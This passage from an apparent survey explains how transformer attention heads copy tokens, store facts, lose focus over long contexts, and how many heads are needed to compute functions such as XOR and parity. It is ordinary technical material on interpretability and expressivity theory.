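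The score can also be negative for a head that copies perfectly. Suppose attending to A gives logits of −1 for A and −2 for B, and attending to B gives −2 for A and −1 for B. The attended token always gets the larger logit, but the eigenvalues are 1 and −3, so the score is −0.5. This can happen because adding a constant to a whole row changes the eigenvalues but not the softmax output.

The score also doesn't show when a head copies. In a 2026 case study of a small transformer that processes Nietzsche's writings character by character, the top head of 24 scored 0.615 and the next scored 0.35. The top head was an induction head. On a handful of test sentences, it mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Its OV table had suggested that it might be closing quotations, because the quotation mark had the largest diagonal entry after adjusting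 for embedding length.

Its OV table also seemed to contain a rule for brackets, since attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing one. But the head attended to the most recent bracket whether or not it still needed closing, so it could not apply the rule reliably. This problem was visible only in the attention pattern, because the OV table gave only the effect of attending to each token.

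### A toy task that one head can solve

A head can also identify a combination of tokens if it attends to several at once. In one toy task, each input contains a fixed query token, some irrelevant tokens and two signals from a set of four. The two signals may be the same, so there are ten possible pairs, and the model must output a different token for each pair. In experiments with one-layer attention-only models, a single head could solve the task once its dimension reached four.

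A simple construction shows that four dimensions are enough. The head attends equally to the two signals in the input and to nothing else. Each signal adds 2 to the logit of every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that signal twice. If the input contains signals 1 and 2, the pair (1, 2) gets 2 + 2 = 4, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) get 3, and no other pair gets more than 2. If the input contains signal 1 twice, (1, 1) gets 6 and the other pairs with a 1 get 4. The head outputs an average instead of a sum, which halves these numbers but keeps their order. The OV table for the four signals has rank four, so this method needs a head dimension of four.

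The task can be solved with fewer than four dimensions. If the signals have the values 0, 1, 3 and 7, their ten possible averages are all different, and the quadratic bias from the earlier example can pick out the right one. One dimension is then enough with the bias, or two without it. The training results partly support this, since two heads of dimension 1 also solved the task perfectly. The single-head experiments are therefore better evidence of which solutions training finds than of what a smaller head can represent.

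With two heads, training usually produced a different method, even when the heads were large enough for the simple one. Each head attended to whichever signal ranked higher in its own ordering, and the two orderings were roughly opposite, so together the heads attended to both signals. Only the correct pair received a positive contribution from both heads.

### Storing facts in the OV circuit

The same circuit can output a fact about the attended token instead of the token itself, for example "Paris" after "France" and "capital". Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer attention-only model can answer every such question about S subjects and R relations, even when the prompt contains irrelevant tokens. Up to logarithmic factors, the head dimensions must add up to at least S + R, and the width must be at least the larger of R and the number of possible answers per relation.

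Wong asks how the number of facts depends on rank. He represents a database as a three-dimensional array with a 1 for each true combination of subject, relation and answer. The array's rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, so a database with many repeated answers can have a low rank. As a lower limit on the attention layer's rank, Wong uses the width plus the number of heads times the OV dimension. He argues that this limit is plausible but does not prove it.

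He then trained very small layers, with a width of at most 6 and up to four heads, on random databases of at most 200 facts. When the right answer only needed the largest logit, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorised databases with an estimated rank of 80. When it needed a probability of at least 75%, the layers could memorise databases whose rank was three to four times their own. At 95% the ratio fell to between one and two, and at 99% the layers failed even on databases of lower rank than their own. As with copying, a few dimensions are enough to rank the right answer first, but giving it a high probability takes many more.

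Wong also let the OV and QK circuits have different dimensions. For a given number of parameters, accuracy rose as he moved dimensions from the QK circuit to the OV circuit. But his prompts contained only a subject and a relation, so the heads had very few tokens to search through. A larger QK circuit could work better on longer texts.

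## How the rest of the context changes what a head copies

A head's OV table gives the effect of putting all of the head's attention on one token. In real text, the head divides its attention among all the tokens up to the query position, so how much it copies from one token depends on the others.

### Reading a one-layer model as a list of rules

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models. The bigram part comes from the current token's vector, which goes straight to the unembedding, so it can raise the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" without any attention. The heads add skip trigrams of the form X … Y → Z, where X is the earlier token, Y is the current one and Z is the next. Anyone with the weights can look up a skip trigram's score in the QK table and its effect in the OV table without running the model.

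Many of the rules make sense. If "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one rule makes "nes" more likely to come next, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other rules compensate for a quirk of tokenisation. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", some heads attend to the earlier complete name and make "alph" more likely. This resembles induction, but the head needs a stored rule for each such word.

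The tables also explain some mistakes, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigram bugs. "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay" are common phrases. A head that supports both must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and attending to "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit receives only "keep", so it cannot adjust its output to the current token. Suppose "keep" adds 3 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" when it has all the attention weight, and it gets a weight of 0.8 from either preposition. The head then adds 2.4 to both logits in both cases, so it also supports "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

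In general, the strength of a rule is a product f₁(X, Y) · f₂(X, Z), and neither factor depends on Y and Z together. Elhage and colleagues often saw such bugs in their one-layer models but did not measure how much they hurt performance. Other parts of the model can compensate for them. If the bigram part gives "bay" a low logit after "in" and "mind" a low logit after "at", the right word still ranks first. Two heads could also avoid the bug if each handled one preposition.

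### Why the rules do not simply add up

The factor f₁ also depends on more than X and Y, because a token that gains attention weight takes it from the others. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote. Critics of the skip-trigram reading consider it a serious problem, and they have a counterexample in a language with only four strings:

ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The model reads three letters and must predict the fourth. After A, C leads to T and D leads to F. After B, C leads to F and D leads to T. Either of the first two letters alone leaves T and F equally likely.

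Rules that simply add up cannot solve this task. Suppose each letter adds a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. Call these amounts a, b, c and d, and let q be the contribution of Q, which is the same in every string. The four strings require:

a + c + q > 0

b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0

b + c + q < 0

Adding the first two lines shows that a + b + c + d + 2q is positive, and adding the last two shows that it is negative, so no choice of amounts can satisfy all four.

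A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task. The table shows what each head does when it reads from Q.

| Token | Score in head 1 | Effect in head 1 | Score in head 2 | Effect in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | none | 20 | none |
| B | 20 | none | −20 | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −20 | none | −20 | none |

If the string starts with A, head 1 puts almost all its attention weight on C or D and gives the correct answer. If the string starts with B, head 1 puts all but about two billionths of its weight on the B and adds almost nothing to the logits. Head 2 does the reverse, so exactly one head is active for each string. A single head cannot solve this task, which is a version of XOR.

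In head 1, the letter B has no effect on any logit, so a search for strong rules in the OV table would skip it. Yet B determines whether the head's other rules apply. Similarly, a head in a language model might attend to nouns in news articles and raise the logits of related nouns. These rules would hurt predictions in Python code, where the same nouns can appear. The head could switch them off by giving Python keywords a high attention score and no effect on the output. If a noun has a score of 5 and a keyword has a score of 12, the noun gets less than 0.1% of the attention weight whenever the keyword is present.

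Defenders of the skip-trigram reading accept the counterexample and describe it as competition between skip trigrams. They compare attention scores to binding affinities in molecular biology. A protein that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly, but the weaker protein still has a binding affinity. A biologist would need a table of these affinities to predict which protein will bind in a new mixture. In the same way, a researcher can use the QK table to calculate the attention weights for any text.

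The two sides also disagree about how much an explanation should rely on the texts a model usually reads. The critics think a token's attention score means little unless one knows which other tokens are likely to appear with it. The defenders worry more about unusual inputs, because a model that is safe on familiar text may fail elsewhere. A list of which tokens block which others in ordinary text might not hold for unusual text. One defender had once studied arithmetic in language models by looking only at arithmetic expressions. The resulting explanation failed on the full training data, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

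The counterexample proves that a one-layer model is not a sum of independent skip trigrams. But the tables, together with the position information and the softmax formula, still determine the model's output on every text. The raw weights also determine the output, so the tables are an advance only if people can use them to predict which skip trigrams will most affect it.

### Competition in a trained model

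Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tested how well such rules describe GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They broke the output of each head into features, which are directions that recur across many texts, and tried to predict from pairs of tokens when each feature would be active. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but they worked less well in later layers.

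Friedman and colleagues also looked for what they call absence rules, in which a distractor token draws attention away from a feature's usual trigger and suppresses the feature. For example, one feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it attracts the head's attention and the feature weakens. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had absence rules. The estimate is rough because they checked only the strongest pair of tokens for each feature.

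Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a feature's main rule also contained a distractor. To test whether the distractor caused the weaker response, Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of it at the start of passages. The feature became weaker with more copies. So in this model, skip trigrams are a good first approximation, but competition changes the result often enough to matter.

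### Repeated tokens

Extra copies of a token increase its total attention weight because each copy has its own term in the softmax. If position doesn't affect the scores, r copies of a token with score s have the same total weight as one token with a score of s + log r. Ten copies of a word with a score of 3 therefore outweigh a single word with a score of 5, since log 10 is about 2.3. The head then copies the more frequent word more strongly, even though its QK circuit gives the other word a higher score.

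The effect of repeating a word depends on how its score compares with the scores of other tokens. Suppose a head divides its attention between one word and the token that marks the start of the text. If the word has a score of 10 and the start token has a score of 0, one copy gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so further copies change almost nothing. If the word has a score of 0 and the start token has a score of 5, one copy gets 0.7%, two get 1.3% and four get 2.6%. The weight is nearly proportional to the number of copies, so the head works as a counter. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

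### How a long text dilutes attention

Even without repeats or strong distractors, many irrelevant tokens can together take most of the weight. Suppose the target's score is Δ higher than the score of every other token, and there are n tokens in total. The target's weight is

w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

Solving for Δ gives the lead the target needs:

Δ = log((n − 1) · w / (1 − w))

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that the weight is still at least w when the other scores vary, as long as each stays at least this far below the target's. The table shows the lead needed for a weight of 99%, and how the weight changes if the lead stays at 11.5 as the text grows.

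| Tokens in the text | Lead needed for 99% | Weight with a lead of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 9% |

Each tenfold increase in context length adds only 2.3 to the required lead. But a head that learned its scores on short texts won't necessarily have this extra margin, because its weight on the target was already close to 1 without it.

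Tokens that score close to the target take far more attention weight from it than clearly irrelevant tokens do. A million tokens that each score 20 below the target leave it with 99.8% of the weight, while ten tokens that each score 2 below leave it with 42%. Dilution is therefore worst when a longer text adds material that resembles the target, such as similar functions in a large code base.

A head with fixed weights cannot keep widening the gap between its highest score and the others as the context grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all scores in a context of n tokens stay within a fixed range of width δ, no token can get more than e^δ / n of the attention, which approaches zero as n grows. They also show that every head in a transformer of any depth has such a range, provided the model's input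 vectors come from a finite set. The proof does not cover models that multiply the scores by a factor that grows with context length.

The theorem matters in practice only if real score ranges are small. Veličković and colleagues measured them in two Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head needs a gap of at least 12.9 to put 99% of its weight on one token, and a head with an average gap could put no more than about 8% there. Some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B, so they could still single out one token. The average may include heads that blend information from many tokens. One code file is a small sample, but it suggests that most of these heads could not put nearly all their weight on a single token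 even at 4,000 tokens.

### Whether trained heads stay sharp

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, the head put nearly all its weight on the largest item. As the sets grew beyond 16 items, its attention gradually spread out until it was close to uniform.

Larger models trained on text show the same trend. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. They used entropy to measure how widely the heads spread their attention. A head that divides its weight equally among k tokens has an entropy of log k. In a model with standard attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, which is equivalent to going from an even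 spread over about 85 tokens to one over about 1,200.

Hu and colleagues tested whether this spread caused the model's errors by multiplying the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the position. At 64,000 tokens the factor is only about 1.2, but it halved the rise in entropy. It also largely restored accuracy at 32,000 tokens on two retrieval tasks. One of them requires picking the right fact from several similar ones in the text, and accuracy on it had dropped from 99% to 4%. Since the model's weights stayed the same, the recovery is good evidence that dilution caused much of the failure at that length.

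In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) followed the effect inside a model with 600 million parameters. They trained the model to read 256 documents and output the code number of the one that answers a question, then gave it up to 10,000 documents. The table shows the size of the right document's contribution relative to the whole output of attention layer 19, how often at least one head in that layer scored that document highest, and how often the model answered correctly.

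| Documents | Relative size of the right document's contribution | Some head ranks it first | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so information from the wrong documents replaced most of what had come from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for a third of the questions, but that document hardly affected the layer's output.

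The heads also became worse at ranking documents. In this model, each document's tokens attend only to that document, so their keys stay the same however many other documents there are. The right document's score still fell as the collection grew, so the queries must have changed. Dilution in earlier layers likely changed them, because later queries depend on those layers' outputs.

Some of the decline occurs because larger collections contain more documents that closely resemble the right answer, an effect unrelated to the softmax. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested a conventional search model, which compares one vector for the question with one vector for each document. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, but the cause is less certain because outside researchers can't inspect its internal attention.

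Two changes brought the smaller model close to the conventional one. One multiplies the attention scores by s · log N, where N is the size of the collection and s is a constant that the model learns. A lead of Δ then becomes sΔ log N, and the target's weight is about

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

If sΔ is greater than 1, this weight no longer shrinks as the collection grows. With 10,000 documents, the change raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. But the right document received only 1.9% of the attention in layer 19, so the learned scores were still too close together. The other change raised accuracy to 18.8% by using the scores in layer 16 to choose 256 documents and hiding the rest from later layers.

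Letting a model write out its reasoning first does not remove the problem, because the model uses the same heads to read the text when it generates each new token. Bansal and colleagues prove that the target's contribution to a head's output at each of these tokens is limited in proportion to the attention weight it receives there. They hid a bug in code and varied how much of the surrounding code Qwen3 models could see, from 5 lines to 10,000. As the length grew, accuracy fell sharply and written reasoning helped less. Longer code is also harder in other ways, so these results alone do not show how much of the drop came from dilution. Bansal and colleagues then adjusted only the query matrices, with a few training steps on the text being read. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-text benchmarks.

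Replacing the softmax can remove the dependence on length altogether. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens share the highest score and all the others are lower by Δ, the k tokens keep all the weight whenever

Δ ≥ k^(−(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

This condition does not depend on the text's length. With α = 2 and one target, a lead of 1 is enough however many tokens the text contains.

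Concentrated attention is useful only if the right token ranks first. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, Native Sparse Attention and HiLS, in which each query selects a fixed number of text blocks. Attention entropy stayed almost constant in both, changing by 0.3 or less at 64,000 tokens, compared with 2.6 for standard attention. But in the simplest retrieval task at that length, a block with the needed fact ranked first in at least one layer in only 10% of cases with Native Sparse Attention, compared with 98% with HiLS. At 512,000 tokens, 64 times the training length, HiLS still answered 99% of the questions in that task correctly, while Native Sparse Attention answered none. HiLS achieved this only with a position encoding that leaves out the slowest rotations; with ordinary rotary encoding, its accuracy had already fallen to zero at 16,000 tokens.

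## How many heads a function of several tokens needs

Predicting the last letter of the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT takes two heads because it is a version of XOR, the function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single head can't compute XOR at any width or precision, because it can combine tokens only in limited ways.

In most of the results below, the input is a string of bits followed by a fixed query token. A linear readout maps the layer's output at that token to an answer of 0 or 1.

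### One head cannot compute XOR

Viswanathan (2026), in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, gave a short proof for two bits. Write the head's output on input x as y(x) = N(x)/D(x). Here D(x) is the sum of the tokens' exponentiated scores, and N(x) is the sum of their value vectors, each multiplied by its exponentiated score. Because the query token is fixed, each term in these sums depends on one bit or on none. The inputs 00 and 11 together contain a 0 and a 1 in each place, and so do 01 and 10. The two pairs therefore have the same totals:

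N(00) + N(11) = N(01) + N(10)

D(00) + D(11) = D(01) + D(10)

Since N(x) = D(x) y(x), the top line becomes

D(00) y(00) + D(11) y(11) = D(01) y(01) + D(10) y(10)

Dividing both sides by the shared total of the D's turns the left side into a weighted average of y(00) and y(11), which is a point on the line segment between them. The right side likewise becomes a point on the segment between y(01) and y(10). Since the two sides are equal, the segments meet. A linear readout splits the space of outputs with a flat boundary, and to compute XOR it would need one segment entirely on each side, which is impossible if they meet. The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on rounding, so neither width nor precision can help.

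One head can compute OR and AND. Suppose it gives every 1 a score and a value of 1, and every other token a score and a value of 0. The output is 0 for the input 00, 0.58 for 01 and 10, and 0.84 for 11. A threshold of 0.3 gives OR, and a threshold of 0.7 gives AND. Computing XOR would require separating 0.58 from both 0 and 0.84, which a single threshold can't do.

A second head that does the same for 0s solves the problem. The two outputs add up to 0.84 for 00 and 11 but to 1.15 for 01 and 10, so thresholding the sum at 1 gives XOR. This works because the second copy of a bit adds less to a head's output than the first.

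*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) proves that one head in this setting can compute exactly the linear threshold functions. Such a function gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and compares the total with a threshold. A head can compute no other functions because comparing N/D with a threshold θ is the same as comparing N − θD with 0, and N − θD is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. Conversely, a head can compute every linear threshold function because it can output any such sum divided by one plus the number of ones, which has the same sign as the sum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the paper's theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

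The question came from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. A linear readout recovered parity only weakly from any single head's output but almost perfectly from all the heads' outputs together.

These limits depend on the query token being fixed. If the model gives its answer at the second bit, one head can compute XOR. The first position has the value −1 and the second has the value +1, regardless of their bits. The head attends to the first position when the bits match and to the second when they differ, so its output is close to −1 for 00 and 11 and close to +1 for 01 and 10. This is possible because the query now depends on the second bit, so a single score can depend on both bits.

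### The alternating sum

Parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, extends XOR to any number of bits. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits.

The answer depends on the difference between the logits of 0 and 1. Head j adds sⱼ(x)/dⱼ(x) to this difference. The denominator dⱼ is the sum of the exponentiated scores. The numerator sⱼ has the same terms, each multiplied by how far that token's value raises the logit of 0 above the logit of 1. To compute parity, the total

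Δ(x) = s₁(x)/d₁(x) + … + sₖ(x)/dₖ(x)

has to be positive when x has an even number of ones and negative when it has an odd number.

The proof first multiplies Δ by the product of its denominators, d₁d₂…dₖ, to get F(x). The denominators are all positive, so F(x) has the same sign as Δ. With two heads, F = s₁d₂ + s₂d₁.

Next, we expand F into monomials. Each monomial is a product of k factors, one from each head, and each factor depends on at most one bit. A monomial can therefore depend on at most k of the k + 1 bits, so there is always at least one bit it does not depend on. For example, with two heads and three bits, a monomial whose factors depend on bits 1 and 3 does not depend on bit 2.

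Finally, we add up F over all 2ᵏ⁺¹ inputs, with a plus sign for inputs with an even number of ones and a minus sign for the rest. If a monomial misses bit 2, for example, we can pair each input with the one that differs from it only in bit 2. The monomial has the same value on both, but the inputs have opposite signs, so the two contributions cancel. Every monomial misses at least one bit, so each one cancels in the same way and the whole sum is zero.

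If the model computed parity, however, F would be positive on every even input and negative on every odd one, so all the signed terms would be positive, and so would their sum. If the model breaks ties in favour of 0, some even terms may be zero, but the odd terms must still be positive, and so must the sum. This contradiction holds for every choice of weights, so the model cannot compute parity. With one head, the sum is F(00) − F(01) − F(10) + F(11), and the proof reduces to the argument for XOR.

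The same argument works when a bit affects several tokens. Suppose P bits determine the input, each token depends on at most one bit, and flipping any one bit reverses the correct answer. By the same cancellation, the layer needs at least P heads. Rajaraman and colleagues use this general form to derive limits for endpoint selection and multi-hop induction.

Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, studies models that give their answer at the last bit, so each factor can depend on two bits. Hsu proves that with a linear readout, these models need at least n/4 heads to compute the parity of n bits. Holding the last bit at 0 gives a stronger bound, because the query token is then fixed again and the model still has to compute the parity of the other n − 1 bits, which takes n − 1 heads.

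### Parity of two bits with two heads

To show that k heads are enough for k bits, Rajaraman and colleagues make the logit difference depend only on c, the number of ones. For two bits it is

Δ(c) = 1 + 3.75/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2)

Each head supplies one of the fractions and half of the constant 1. In head 1, a 0 has an exponentiated score of 0.5 and a 1 has 1.5, so the exponentiated scores of the two bits add up to c + 1. In head 2, the exponentiated scores are 1 and 2, which add up to c + 2. The query token's score is too low to have almost any effect. In head 1, a 0 has the value 4.25 and a 1 has the value 1.75. In head 2, the values are −3.875 and −1.6875. The table shows the resulting averages.

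| Number of ones | Output of head 1 | Output of head 2 | Sum | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.250 | −3.875 | 0.375 | even |
| 1 | 2.375 | −2.417 | −0.042 | odd |
| 2 | 1.750 | −1.688 | 0.063 | even |

Both outputs shrink towards zero as c grows, but at different rates, so their sum can change sign twice. For k bits, the construction starts from a polynomial that has roots at ½, 1½, …, k − ½ and so changes sign between each whole number and the next. Dividing it by (c + 1)(c + 2)…(c + k) gives an expression that splits into k fractions, one for each head.

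The margins in this construction shrink quickly as the number of bits grows. With ten bits, the smallest logit difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which remains after head outputs of magnitude in the hundreds of thousands nearly cancel. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic would be much larger than this difference. Other weights might give larger margins, but the theorem guarantees only that the sign is right in exact arithmetic.

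### Functions that count ones

A function of n bits is symmetric if it depends only on how many of the bits are 1. Viswanathan and colleagues found that a symmetric function needs exactly as many heads as the number of times its answer changes as the number of ones rises from 0 to n. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, independently proved the same result for models without position information. A majority vote changes its answer once, so it needs one head. The function "exactly three of the ten bits are 1" changes twice, so it needs two. Parity changes at every step, so it needs n.

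The result also shows that a layer with n − 1 heads can compute parity on every string except the one made up entirely of ones, because a function that differs from parity only on that string changes value n − 1 times. The layer is then wrong on just one of the 2ⁿ inputs. For strings of 100 random bits, 20 heads can compute parity on strings with 40 to 60 ones and give a constant answer outside that range. They are then right about 98% of the time, because most random strings have close to 50 ones.

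A fixed number of heads becomes less accurate as the strings get longer. Hsu derives a bound under which accuracy on random strings approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The bound contains large factors, so it is not very informative for short strings.

For functions that are not symmetric, the threshold degree sets a lower limit on the number of heads. It is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answer on every input. Clearing the denominators turns k heads that compute the function into such a polynomial of degree at most k, so the function needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree. Some functions need more, such as a ten-bit function from Viswanathan and colleagues that has threshold degree 2 but needs at least three heads. With two heads, F is always a sum of two products of linear expressions, and no polynomial of that form has the right signs for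 this function.

### Why width and precision stop helping

The model's answers on n bits depend on only 4n + 2 numbers per head, or 4kn + 2k for k heads. Each head has two numbers for the query token and two for each of the two possible bits at each position: the weight the head gives that token and how far the token's value shifts the logit difference. A wider model uses more parameters to compute the same number of these quantities.

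Rajaraman and colleagues turn this into an explicit limit. If k heads can compute a function with two possible answers at any width, they can compute it at a width of 2k + 1. The output depends on the token embeddings only through their dot products with 2k vectors, a query direction and a readout direction for each head. 2k dimensions are enough to produce any set of these dot products, and the construction needs one more dimension for the query token. A layer of three heads with a width of 7 can therefore compute every such function of a thousand bits that it could compute with a width of 10,000.

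The corresponding bound on precision is much looser. The weights give the right answers if they satisfy a finite list of strict inequalities (after a small adjustment to remove ties). They can change slightly without breaking any of these inequalities, so fractions with a limited number of digits are enough. But the bound on the number of digits grows exponentially with the number of heads times the number of bits, so it doesn't show that ordinary precision is enough.

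### Most functions need an enormous number of heads

There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits, because each of the 2ⁿ inputs can have either of two answers. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate how many of these functions k heads can compute. After they clear the denominators, the answer on each input is the sign of a polynomial in the roughly 4kn numbers that define the model. They then estimate how many combinations of signs these 2ⁿ polynomials can have.

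With a single variable, M polynomials of degree g have at most gM roots in total. The roots cut the number line into at most gM + 1 intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval. Warren's 1968 theorem extends this to v variables, where there are at most (CgM/v)ᵛ sign combinations for some constant C. Here M is 2ⁿ, g is at most k + 1 and v is proportional to kn, so the total is at most 2^O(kn²), where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

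For k heads to compute even a small fraction of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits, kn² must be about as large as 2ⁿ. Almost all of these functions therefore need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads, whatever the width and precision. For 30 bits, this is more than a million heads if we ignore the constant.

But 2ⁿ heads are always enough. Any function of n bits is a sum of products of those bits with whole-number coefficients, such as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for XOR. One head can compute each product almost exactly. The query token attends to itself if all the bits in the product are 1. If any of them is 0, that bit has a much higher score and takes nearly all the weight. The readout multiplies each head's output by its coefficient and adds the results. For XOR this takes three heads, one more than necessary.

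The same method gives a limit on how many heads joint embeddings can save compared with additive ones. If k heads can compute a function with joint embeddings, then on the order of nᵏ heads can compute it with additive embeddings.

The counting argument does not give a specific function that needs exponentially many heads. Rajaraman and colleagues leave finding a natural example as an open problem. Parity is not an example, since it needs only n heads.

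### A stronger readout can replace heads

All these limits assume a linear readout. A head that gives two bits equal weight outputs the fraction of ones, y, which is 0, ½ or 1. The expression y(1 − y) is zero for 00 and 11 and positive for 01 and 10, so a quadratic readout can compute XOR from one head.

Hsu and Xu proved a general rule for readouts that are polynomials:

(degree of the readout) × (number of heads) ≥ threshold degree

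The rule holds because the heads' combined output is a ratio of polynomials whose degree is at most the number of heads, and the readout multiplies that degree by its own degree. For symmetric functions, every combination that satisfies the rule works. The parity of 12 bits takes 12 heads with a linear readout, six with a quadratic one, three with a readout of degree four and one with a readout of degree 12. Here too, widening the value vectors does not reduce the number of heads needed.

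The readout can also be a feed-forward network. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved in 2026 that an attention layer followed by a network of fixed size cannot compute parity on long inputs. As Hsu explains, their proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Parity on n bits has average sensitivity n, while an attention layer with a fixed-size network has at most √n times a power of log n.

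Hsu's own result applies to a network with a fixed number of layers ℓ, at most w units in each layer, and limited weights. If the margin between the network's two answers shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, then the number of heads times w^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n.

With a large enough feed-forward network, a layer needs only one head to compute parity. The head outputs the fraction of ones, and the network computes a zigzag function that is low at 0, high at 1/n, low at 2/n and so on. The exact parity limit therefore applies only to attention-only layers. In a standard layer with too few heads, the feed-forward network has to compute more of the function.

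### Minimum and maximum from one vector

A layer's output often has to serve several later computations. Hsu and Xu study a simple case where the input is a list of n whole numbers between 1 and M. One linear readout must identify the smallest number in the list, and another must identify the largest from the same output vector. For two bits, the smallest is their AND, the largest is their OR, and XOR is OR minus AND.

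Two heads can do this with short value vectors. One gives smaller numbers much higher scores, so nearly all of its weight goes to the minimum, and the other does the same for the maximum. Each number's value vector can have about 8 ln M entries, each +1 or −1.

A single head has to compromise between finding the maximum and finding the minimum. Suppose it gives larger numbers more weight. The lists 3, 7, 7, …, 7 and 7, 7, 7, …, 7 have different minimums, but the 3 gets less than 1/n of the weight, so the two outputs are almost the same. The head can detect the 3 only if the 3's value vector is clearly different from those of all larger numbers. If the head gives smaller numbers more weight, the maximum is hard to detect for the same reason.

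Scores that rise and fall irregularly do not help either, by a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. Any sequence of (N − 1)² + 1 numbers contains N that, read in order, never decrease or never increase. In 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, for example, the numbers 3, 4 and 5 rise. So among the numbers from 1 to M, there are always about √M whose scores put either the minimum or the maximum at a disadvantage. The value vectors for those numbers must all stand out from one another, which takes many dimensions or many digits.

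Let the value vectors have d entries with p binary digits after the point, and let their length be at most L. Hsu and Xu prove that a single head needs

d (1 + p + log₂ L) ≥ min(⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋)

For lists of 20,001 numbers between 1 and 100 million, the right side is 10,000. In the construction with two heads, each head has 148 entries of ±1, and the left side is about 680. The gap widens quickly as M and n increase, because the right side grows with the square root of M or with n, while the left side grows roughly with the logarithm of M.

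Enough width or precision overcomes this limit, unlike the one for XOR. If every number has its own dimension, one head can support both readouts. Hsu and Xu could not extend the bound to non-linear readouts in general, but they show that any readout with limited steepness fails on long lists unless the value vectors are far apart. Such a readout cannot separate outputs as close together as those of the two lists above.

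### When a feed-forward network follows the heads

In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar difficulty to bound the size of the feed-forward network. Their target functions apply D different functions to the tokens, take the minimum of each over at least a quarter of the sequence, and combine the D minimums smoothly. For numbers x between 0 and 1, for example, the sum of the maximum and minimum has D = 2, because the maximum is one minus the minimum of 1 − x.

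With D heads of dimension 2, the number of parameters needed grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and the exponent does not depend on the sequence length T. With s heads, where s is less than D, it must grow at least like (1/ε)^q, where

q = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((r + 1)s + 1) − 1

and r is the head dimension. For the sum of the maximum and the minimum over 1,000 tokens, a single head of dimension 2 gives q = 61, so each halving of the error multiplies the required size by at least 2⁶¹, up to constants. At a head dimension of 64, q is only about 2.8. Width can therefore compensate for missing heads here, as it could not with a linear readout. If the head dimension is at least as large as the whole input, one head can pass everything on and leave the computation to the feed-forward network.

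The lower bound assumes that no weight is larger than 1. With too few heads, some pairs of sequences with clearly different answers produce almost the same attention output. Only a very steep function can map such similar outputs to the different answers, and a network with small weights has to be large to be that steep. Without the limit on weights, a smaller network with large weights might work.

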